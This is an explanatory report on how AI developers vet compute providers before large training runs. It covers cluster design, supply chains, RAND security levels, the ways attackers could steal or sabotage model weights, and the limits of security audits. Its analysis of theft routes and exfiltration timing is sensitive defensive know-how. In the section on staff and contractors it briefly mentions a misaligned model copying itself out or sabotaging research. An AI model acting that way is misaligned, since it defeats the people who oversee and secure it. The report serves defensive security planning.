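# Vetting compute providers before large AI training runs

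## Who supplies the compute for a large training run, and what vetting must settle

Vetting a compute provider means checking whether a supplier of AI chips, data centers or cloud services is fit to host the training of a large AI model. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which often train models on machines they do not own, do most of this vetting, though governments have started to do some too. Much of it resembles what any firm does with an important supplier. Unlike most suppliers, however, a compute provider holds the customer's main asset in a form that anyone with the right access can copy, and some providers sell competing models.

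*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI development and deployment, including firms that supply only themselves. Vetting concerns only firms that supply others.

### Why training needs one large cluster and serving does not

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes next. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) describes it as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

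A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and its training data are each too large for a single chip, so developers split both across many chips that exchange results at every step, as *FailBench* (2026), a study of how training systems survive crashes, explains. In each step, every group of chips runs its own portion of the data through the model and calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. The groups then add up these changes over the network, and all of them apply the same update. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds in runs at Meta. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common AI chips.) No group can continue until the sums are ready, so one stalled chip idles every chip that waits for it. *SCOUT* (2026) makes this point about runs that can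 occupy a cluster for months.

When a chip fails in a conventional run, the whole job stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint, which include the weights, the training algorithm's running averages for them, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and a step counter. A thief who copies a checkpoint gets the model and much of what is needed to continue training it.

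When all the GPUs in a cluster must work in step, the time lost to failures grows quickly with the cluster's size. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. Their remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas of thousands of GPUs each, so that only the replica with the fault restarts and the others keep running. That raised the useful share to 80%. A cluster of this size also spreads over several buildings, and signals between buildings take 30 times as long as signals within a rack. The customer therefore has to test and guard the links between buildings as well as the machines.

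A large training run typically uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, though few developers say how many a given run used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4, now an old model, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The same article gives an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would need at least 200,000 chips for about three months. Many current runs are much smaller. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. By You's estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 20,000 chips for the same three months, or fewer if the chips were newer.

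Serving a finished model, called inference, differs from training because a small group of machines can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests without waiting for any other group, so OpenAI and Anthropic can serve users from scattered sites. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reported that both companies were looking for existing facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts for this purpose, while the giant campuses meant for training were still under construction. For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs, draws more than 300 megawatts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*.

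Reinforcement learning combines training with work much like serving. Some machines generate attempts at a task, and a training cluster adjusts the weights according to how the attempts scored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a generating machine that fails only has to reload the weights and is back in under a minute, while the training cluster needs its checkpoints. This difference matters more than it used to because, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once took 90 to 99% of all training compute, but later stages can now use a significant amount. Generating and serving machines require less reliability from a provider than a training cluster does, but more security, because every site that runs the model holds a copy of it.

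### The companies between a developer and its chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Server builders then mount the chips in machines. Antoine Buteau names Dell and Supermicro among the suppliers at this stage in an overview of the chip-rental market. One company may own the building, another may run its power and cooling, and a third may sell the developer time on the machines as a cloud service.

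The best-known cloud services belong to the hyperscalers, very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that these three, together with Meta and Oracle, accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Neoclouds are newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips and often own little else. CoreWeave, the largest company that only rents out AI chips, had 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them from other companies, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

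How much of the compute supply chain a customer controls depends on what it rents. Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* distinguishes two products. The landlord of a shell provides a building with enough power, and the tenant can own the chips, design the network and run the software that controls them. A seller of managed compute supplies and operates both the building and the servers. The article discusses hyperscalers as tenants, but AI developers face the same choice. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a data-centre developer to rely less on cloud providers. A direct lease removes the cloud provider from the chain, but the customer still depends on the landlord.

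The main security question about each arrangement is who runs the management plane, the systems and networks used to start, update, monitor and repair the machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, set up storage and networks, control user identities and handle auditing. Someone who controls that zone may be able to change a machine and also alter the record of who changed it. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project, so it covers only part of what a customer rents.

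The chain can get long, as in a 2026 deal in which Anthropic agreed to buy about $35 billion of computing from Lambda, a neocloud, at a site in Nueces County, Texas. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, identifies the main parties. An announcement by Hut 8 (2026), the bitcoin miner building the site, adds the utility and the contractors.

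| Role | Company at the Texas site |
| --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Nvidia |
| Server builder | Not named in either account |
| Electricity, equipment, engineering | American Electric Power, Vertiv, Jacobs |
| Builder and operator of the data centre | Hut 8 |
| Holder of the lease | Nvidia |
| Cloud service | Lambda, in which Nvidia is an investor |
| Developer | Anthropic |

Anthropic's contract is with Lambda, but Hut 8 operates the building and Nvidia holds the lease on it. A vetter who questions only Lambda learns little about whose staff can physically access the machines, or what happens to Anthropic's capacity if Lambda and Nvidia have a dispute. The terms between Lambda and Nvidia are not public. Outsiders had even less information earlier in the year, when the release carried in IREI's *Hut 8 commercializes first phase of 1 GW Beacon Point* described a 15-year lease for AI training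 and inference and identified the tenant only as "a high-investment-grade company". Ownership can be even harder to trace, because data-centre developers or outside investors may hold a share of computing power that Epoch AI credits to a single AI company.

### What a vetter has to find out, and when

Vetting has to settle whether the cluster works, who can access the model, and whether the provider will keep supplying the cluster on fair terms.

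A cluster works if it delivers the promised speed, keeps running and computes correctly. Faulty hardware sometimes gives a wrong result without raising an error (silent data corruption), and such errors can affect a run for a long time before anyone notices. A developer may have nothing to test before signing. Anthropic signed a $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale for a West Virginia data centre that did not yet exist, and Financial Express reports that Anthropic will use the chips there from late 2027. Before the cluster is built, a developer can study the design, look at the provider's other sites and write into the contract what the finished cluster must achieve. The main tests of the cluster itself come before handover, and monitoring has to continue through the run because sound machines wear out.

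Access to the model creates risks beyond theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the copying of weights and training data, sabotage or poisoning during a run, and attacks through hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into devices). Those with access could be outside hackers, state agents, the provider's staff, or the provider itself. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough for a provider to tell that a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. Even an honest provider would have this information, which would be useful to one that builds rival models.

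The developer should ask this question mainly before signing the contract, which settles where the machines are and who administers them. It should ask again at handover, before any weights arrive, and keep asking during the run, when staff and software change. Answering the question can also delay a run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but postponed it by at least six weeks, to January, partly to improve the security around its weights.

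Losing a cluster halfway for commercial reasons stops a training run just as broken machines would. The developer could continue from its latest checkpoint elsewhere only if tens of thousands of suitable chips were available. A provider might go bankrupt, lose its own lease, raise its prices or give its own models priority. Anthropic warns investors in its stock-market prospectus that the big cloud companies compete with it and could favour their own products in pricing or in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, another maker of competing models, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once the run has started, it can do little more than watch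 for trouble and enforce the terms it negotiated.

### Why a regulator wants different answers

A developer weighs all this against price and delay, and one that badly needs chips may sensibly accept some risk of theft. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC the company judges possible sites by performance, reliability, timing and cost. The spokesperson did not mention security, but a single press statement is weak evidence of how the company treats it.

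The public might not accept the same risk, because if a hostile state steals the weights of a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the contract. Heim and colleagues therefore treat protection against theft as a public good and suggest that the law could require it. A regulator has much less reason to care whether a developer wastes half of its rented hours. Its concern with the terms of supply is competition across the market, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that US and British authorities were already looking into ties between AI companies and large compute providers.

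A regulator also needs evidence that outsiders can check, whereas a developer can satisfy itself with a site visit and a private report. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the postponed run or can confirm when pretraining begins. A regulator with no right to inspect would be in the same position.

Much of the policy literature on compute providers is about providers vetting their customers, rather than the reverse. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records of large users, verify who they are and what they are running, and cut off those who break the rules. They built on a 2023 US executive order, since defunct, that called for know-your-customer checks on foreign clients. The two kinds of vetting can conflict, because a provider needs to see into a customer's work to verify it, while a developer worried about its weights wants the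 provider to see as little as possible. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the machine's operator while the data is in use, will one day let customers prove what they are running without revealing anything else.

### The kinds of evidence

In a threat analysis, experts work out how an insider or an intruder could reach a model. Some also grade the defences by the attacker they would stop, as the US research institute RAND does with its security levels. A certificate records an assessor's finding that a provider meets a written standard within a stated scope. Functional tests run a finished cluster under load before the customer accepts it. Operating records from earlier runs show how often machines of a certain type failed and how much time their users lost. Researchers stage attacks to find out whether a protection holds, and hardware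 attestation gives the customer a signed statement of the software and firmware a machine is running. Official reviews add the judgement of a government, which can sometimes demand documents that a customer cannot. Case reports from the press and company filings describe how providers and developers have dealt with each other after signing a contract.

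## Threat analyses: how a provider or an intruder could reach a model

A threat analysis starts from a system's design and needs no access to working machines, so a vetter can analyse a data centre that exists only as drawings and contracts. Much of the published work on AI data centres uses the scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money. They then listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and asked experts to score how feasible each was for each class, from 1 to 5. A defence against an attack first appears at the lowest security level (SL) whose attacker class scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of states, so the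 defences against them start at SL4 or SL5.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND sequel about trade secrets other than weights. It keeps the same classes and gives a rough upper limit for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Most that one attack involves | A measure new at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Logs of access to sensitive files |
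| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access | A software interface that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
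| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND wrote the scale for developers, and a provider controls only some of the security it covers. The developer decides which of its employees may use the weights and which code may read them, while the provider hires the guards and disposes of broken drives. A level therefore describes the two companies together, and if a provider calls itself "SL3", that can mean at most that it has done its share. Strong security in one place does not make up for weakness in another, since a thief needs only one route that works. RAND also warned that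 its lists were not a complete standard and should not be used for certification.

Each feasibility score is a rough estimate of whether a single operation would succeed, assuming that the attacker tries and the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences. The scores do not estimate how often attackers try, so they are not forecasts. The experts, just over 30 in all, largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the strongest states. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper half of the scale is therefore informed opinion. Public records cannot settle the dispute, because national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

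None of this work rates a named provider. The closest it comes is an informal guess about developers by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that no company had published such figures, and her guess is now a year and a half old.

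### A design that only runs finished models

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach because it thought off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that could be built now from proven technology. Much of the difference is that the earlier work assumed customers would want to reach a model online at any time, whereas the new facility has limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits rule out many other uses.

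The design relies on three techniques. Partitioning splits the facility into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one still cannot read the others. Data diodes connect the compartments with links that physically carry data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot use a link for two-way communication. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification, and RAND applies it to the protocols that carry data between compartments. Such a proof does not catch mistakes in the specification itself. A diode that points outwards can also carry stolen weights as well as answers to users, so the facility still has to control what reaches the diode and how fast.

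*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026, shows similar reasoning at an earlier stage. To protect an AI data centre from a hostile state, Comer and Young listed the steps in its work, cut every step and feature it could do without, and wrote rules for the parts that remained. The result was a special-purpose site that tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software without networking, takes in few physical supplies and has almost no staff. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This is a problem for anyone who rents compute, because a commercial cloud is a general-purpose system with added controls.

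Such a building is poorly suited to training. A finished model can run for months on the same software, but during a training run engineers change code, new data arrives, and machines break. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues expect on 100,000 GPUs, technicians and spare parts would be going in and out all day even if only a small share of failures needed them. A developer could move the model in after training, but by then the weights would have spent weeks or months on a much more open cluster.

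Present hardware may also be inadequate to protect model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a device that would hold the weights and perform only the operations needed for inference. It cites estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist physical tampering by a state needs another 18 months to four years of development. RAND's facility may not need such hardware if guards and restricted access keep attackers away from the machines. A rented site with ordinary access could not rely on those protections.

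### What SL5 would take for training

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published its first draft of requirements for securing both training and inference, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft requires weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a larger network with no outside connection. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and engineers may not work there interactively. Most research happens in the larger network, away from the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and anything too big for that limit must leave on encrypted disks.

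Each enclave must occupy a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. That rule conflicts with training across several sites, which must exchange updates at every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange is 2 terabytes, so with the 20-second steps that Meta reported, the link would have to carry about 800 gigabits a second. Transporting disks by road would be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and they speculate about a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates once a day. They list the security of long-distance links as an open question. A developer that needs several distant sites for one run should not expect any provider to offer SL5 under these rules.

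The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded rooms and security features inside chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. IFP, a US think tank, divides the work into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. It notes that a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, unlike the fixed, minimal software of the inference design.

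The long lead times are the most useful part for a vetter. A customer that signs before the building exists, as Anthropic did with Nscale, can still ask for shielding, separate entrances and a separate management network. Adding these to a finished building costs more and may be impossible.

### The routes in, and what to ask about each

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on 21 security specialists. It singles out three neglected kinds of attack: reading secrets from the electrical or radio emissions of hardware, tampering with equipment before installation, and moving weights out of the data centre after a break-in. It gives priority to weaknesses that several vendors and providers share responsibility for fixing. A developer that rents a cluster takes on that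 shared responsibility, so the vetter has to find out which company controls access for each route of attack.

**Physical entry.** The building's operator decides who gets in, and the developer may have no contract with that operator, as with Hut 8 at Anthropic's Texas site. Guards, repair technicians and cooling engineers all have reasons to be near the machines. Someone at a server can remove a drive or attach a device, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer. An attacker close enough to measure a machine's emissions may learn encryption keys without touching anything. IAPS thinks AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and outside researchers can't easily check because manufacturers keep their designs private.

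The main danger is theft of the model, though anyone with physical access to a machine can also damage a training run. A vetter should ask for a month of entry logs, the repair orders that explain the visits, and records of what happened to discarded drives. Thiergart and colleagues would go much further, with interlocking double doors at every entrance and two cleared people present at all times.

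**Parts tampered with before delivery.** Chip makers, server builders, shippers and suppliers of items such as cables and cooling equipment handle the hardware before it arrives. A hidden flaw in a chip could let an attacker copy weights or corrupt calculations, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They want the customer to test a sample of chips before accepting them, checking that the main computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip gives valid proof of its identity and settings, and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

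Such tests show that the advertised features work on the sample, but a backdoor designed to stay inactive during testing would pass them. The vetter should therefore also ask where each important component came from, who handled it on the way, and whether the provider's security terms bind its subcontractors. The answers may be incomplete because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, few companies make AI hardware and buyers have little leverage over them. However, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought such a hardware attack much harder for weak attackers than tampering with open-source software, which almost anyone can try.

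**Firmware and the management plane.** Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, repair and reinstall the machine remotely. NVIDIA, whose own systems use these controllers, warns that an attacker who takes one over can gain a lasting foothold in every system the controller manages, often without leaving detectable signs. The provider's administrators have this access as part of their jobs. The firmware's suppliers also have it through their updates, and anyone who steals an administrator's login gains it too.

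The management plane exposes more than any other route. One of its administrators may be able to copy weights, alter a run, read the developer's code and switch off the alarms. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as the most sensitive network on the site and isolating it from the rest. A vetter should ask for a network diagram that shows the separation, a list of every account with administrator rights, and the procedure for approving and signing firmware. The logs should go where the provider's administrators cannot edit them. The vetter may also want to ask whether the developer can hold the controller passwords itself, which is easier in a leased building than in a managed cloud.

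Storage administrators, backup services and whoever repairs the disks may all be able to reach a checkpoint, and with it the model. RAND's list of attacks includes finding an extra copy in a less secure place, which would defeat an otherwise excellent defence. The vetter should ask for a list of every place a checkpoint can end up, including backups and failed disks, and for evidence that deletion works.

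Encryption prevents a storage administrator from reading checkpoints if only the developer holds the keys. The chips still have to work on unencrypted weights, which confidential computing tries to protect during use. Someone who can modify a checkpoint can also sabotage the run, because the changes carry over into all later training. The developer can guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint when the run saves it, storing the fingerprint elsewhere, and checking that the checkpoint still matches it before every restart.

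**Shared networks.** Training moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside the data centre, while conventional security tools mostly monitor traffic entering and leaving it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks connecting AI chips have no points where a defender could inspect traffic, and that monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may not be able to handle the volume. Its analysis covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant. A rented data centre may have other customers, and a mistake in the settings that keep customers apart could expose weights, training data or the updates passing between chips.

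The provider's network engineers have this access, as does anyone who can tap a fibre between two buildings. A vetter should find out which switches the developer would share with other customers, who owns the fibre, and when someone last tried to cross from one customer's network into another's. Thiergart and colleagues ask for encryption between chips as well as between sites, with each link between sites passing through two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

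**Staff and contractors.** Many of the people already mentioned don't need to break in because their jobs give them access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed on the remedy. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. A developer can shorten its own access list but must rely on the provider for the provider's list, so a vetter should ask how many people hold each privileged role, who employs them, what checks each has passed, and how quickly the provider closes their accounts when they leave.

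Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of private background checks as the best a company can do without government clearances, but leave open whether these are enough against a capable state. Requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation helps even if the checks fail, because an attacker then has to recruit or deceive both. Thiergart and colleagues also expect a less familiar insider threat, a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. Many of the same defences apply, but their first draft has no measures specific to this threat.

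### How long it takes to copy a model

All these routes give an attacker access to the weights. To steal them over a network, the attacker must also get a very large file out, which gives defenders an advantage. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes of data or repeat them over the phone.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is that size divided by the speed of the outgoing link. A thief could cut the file to a quarter of its size by rounding each weight to four bits, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run, though the model would lose some quality.

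| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Rounded copy (0.5 terabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 0.5 megabits a second | 370 days | 93 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the link's full capacity without interruption. A full checkpoint would take several times longer to transfer, but a thief who wants only the model doesn't need the rest of the training state.

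A limit of 10 megabits per second lengthens a theft from minutes to days or weeks, during which the defender may notice it. How much this delay helps depends on the monitoring. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. If detection takes that long, an 18-day transfer time gives no protection. The defender needs either a much lower limit or a good chance of spotting the transfer within days.

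RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits on outbound bandwidth. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and crippling. Whether a limit is practical seems to depend on the work. At about four bytes for each token (a word or part of a word), 10 megabits a second carries about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for thousands of simultaneous users but not for the largest commercial services. A training cluster that keeps its checkpoints inside may have little to send out besides logs and test results. A run spread over distant sites cannot work under any useful limit, because the updates it exchanges are about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues note that such limits assume a model is far larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, and they ask for other controls where that assumption does not hold.

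A limit on outbound data also has to cover every route out of the site. IAPS distinguishes the main network from the management network and from covert channels. If the main link is held to 10 megabits per second but a management link runs at a gigabit, a thief can copy two terabytes over the management link in an afternoon. That much data also fits on a pocket-sized drive. The vetter should therefore ask for a list of every cable that leaves the site, and ask who can change the limit. RAND specified hardware enforcement because an administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, could raise a limit set in software.

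### What a limit on outgoing data misses

Some of a developer's most valuable secrets can fit in a short description or a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A ten-kilobyte file crosses a 10-megabit-per-second link in less than a hundredth of a second, and an engineer can take the same idea home without using a network.

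Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing such knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. In a rented cluster, that means guarding the developer's code and experiment records from the provider's administrators as carefully as the weights. They add that a stolen training method is most valuable to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. That description fits a provider with its own frontier models better than most criminals.

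Limits on outgoing data cannot stop sabotage, because an attacker may need to send only a small change into the cluster, in the training data, the code or a checkpoint. Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage would become more tempting as rival countries drew level in AI, because the side that lost weeks or months might never catch up. Her hardest case was covert sabotage that makes a model slightly worse and wastes the developer's resources. Such an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary fault, since crashes and silent data corruption are expected on a large cluster.

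Signed code and checkpoint fingerprints make changes to software and saved states easier to detect, but poisoned training data can arrive through the normal intake process with valid documentation. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area, where it is screened automatically and people review anything flagged. They admit that no available method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker. The developer can at least keep its own record, inaccessible to the provider, of the data, code and checkpoints used in each stage of the run, so that it knows how far back to restart if it later finds tampering.

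## Certificates, audits and approval in stages

Providers usually answer the first questions from a threat analysis with documents. US cloud customers most often see SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorizations. Each records that an outside assessor compared part of the provider's business with written criteria. How useful it is to the vetter depends largely on which part the assessor examined and when.

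### What the assessors look at

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its system and lists its controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it relies on, such as closing an employee's account within a day of departure. An accounting firm then gives an opinion on them. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep reviewing both. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use.

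| Document | Assessor | What the assessor examines | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | Whether the listed controls are in place and suitably designed | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | The same, plus samples of records that show whether the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | Policies, risk assessments, and samples of controls and sites | Three years, with a smaller audit each year |
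| FedRAMP authorization | Accredited assessor, after which a federal official decides | Controls that the government has set, with scans and a penetration test | Continuing, with monthly scans and yearly reassessment |

The provider normally pays the assessor in all three schemes. Under SOC 2 it also writes its own controls, so two clean reports can describe very different levels of protection. Under ISO 27001 it considers 93 reference controls and justifies each one it leaves out in a "statement of applicability", which a vetter should request along with the one-page certificate. FedRAMP gives the provider less choice. Its traditional process uses more than 300 controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, for moderately sensitive systems, and just over 400 for highly sensitive ones. Since 2025 the programme has been moving from written descriptions towards automated evidence.

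Sampling works well for checking whether a provider routinely follows a procedure. Suppose an auditor checks 25 of a year's staff departures to see whether the provider closed each account on time. If the provider closed 10% of accounts late, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If it closed 2% late, the sample has a 60% chance of missing them all. Sampling is a poor way to find one planted account, because a random sample of 25 from a list of 1,000 administrators has only a 2.5% chance of including it.

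Certification bodies may sample buildings too. When they first audit a company with many similar sites for ISO 27001, a common minimum is to visit the square root of the number of sites, though auditors are supposed to add sites with unusual risks. A provider the size of CoreWeave, with 49 data centres, could in principle be certified after auditors visit seven, and those seven might not include the one the customer will use.

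### What the scope can leave out

Many providers rent their buildings, and SOC 2 lets them exclude the landlord from the audit through the carve-out method. The report names the landlord and lists the controls that the provider assumes the landlord has, but the auditor does not test them. At Anthropic's Texas site, where Lambda sells the cloud service and Hut 8 operates the building, a carve-out report on the cloud service could be accurate and favourable without any evidence about Hut 8's guards. The vetter would also need Hut 8's report, and would have to check that it covers the same months and includes the controls that Lambda assumed were in place.

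The landlord may also run the power and cooling. According to WilmerHale's legal guide for builders, *Data Center Security* (2026), attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, forcing the affected stores to throw out stock. A similar attack on a data centre's cooling could halt a training run even if the attackers had no access to the servers.

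Firmware can also go untested. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and malicious changes to it can survive a full reinstallation. SOC 2 calls for controls on system changes, but a provider may satisfy that with good procedures for operating-system updates while nobody checks the management controllers. FedRAMP's moderate and high lists include a control on firmware integrity, though the provider helps define which firmware it covers. A vetter should ask which devices were tested and against what reference copy.

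Type 2 reports are least suited to new buildings, where much of the largest training will happen, because the auditor has to examine months of operation. If Nscale's West Virginia site for Anthropic opened in October 2027 and Nscale chose a six-month period, the period would end in April 2028 and the auditor would need weeks more to write the report. A three-month training run that began on opening day would have ended in January. Until the Type 2 report is ready, the provider can offer only a Type 1 report on the site, or reports on its other sites.

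Older sites have a smaller version of the same problem. Providers often cover the period since the last audit with a "bridge letter", which no auditor verifies and in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed. A FedRAMP approval applies only within a stated boundary, which may be a separate government region of the provider's cloud, so a commercial customer elsewhere in that cloud cannot assume that the same controls apply.

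These documents are still useful. A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists the exceptions the auditor found, which are often more informative than the overall opinion. A report with no exceptions that covers the right site is decent evidence that the provider handles accounts, updates and visitors carefully, which is much of what stops the weaker attackers on RAND's scale. But neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires a provider to withstand attacks by a capable state.

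### Standards for AI data centres

The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices and several NIST standards, to find where their assumptions about architecture, enforcement points and visibility fail in an AI data centre. Because the networks between AI chips have no inspection points, a provider can meet a requirement to monitor its network boundary while the traffic that contains the model goes unmonitored.

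Guo and Tomlinson likewise conclude that nobody has established standards specifically for AI data centre security. They also object that traditional audits take snapshots, while the models, data and storage in an AI data centre change all the time. They want automatic logs wherever someone touches the data, records of administrators' access, and a chain of custody that follows each dataset from its arrival to its effect on the weights. They admit that collecting all this without slowing the chips is a hard engineering problem, and that failures that occur daily or even hourly make unusual events harder to pick out.

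One of their proposals, "verification by design", would have operators build testing and compliance monitoring into a data centre from the start and show the results continuously. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for that now, as a live feed of access records and configuration changes alongside the annual report. The customer could also ask how the provider clears a chip's memory between users, because Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next user may be able to read any data left there.

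Providers cannot yet meaningfully comply with the draft, because it analyses threats and suggests remedies but sets no requirements that an assessor could check. Guo and Tomlinson published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. NIST does not appear to have released a revised version since. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment, which would form part of a framework for the whole data centre.

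NIST's draft guidance may gain influence through contracts before any law requires it. In Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley points out that NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies but has a history of becoming procurement terms, as SP 800-53 did through FedRAMP. Wiley also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, yet devotes more of its measures to operators. That emphasis would help a developer negotiating with a provider.

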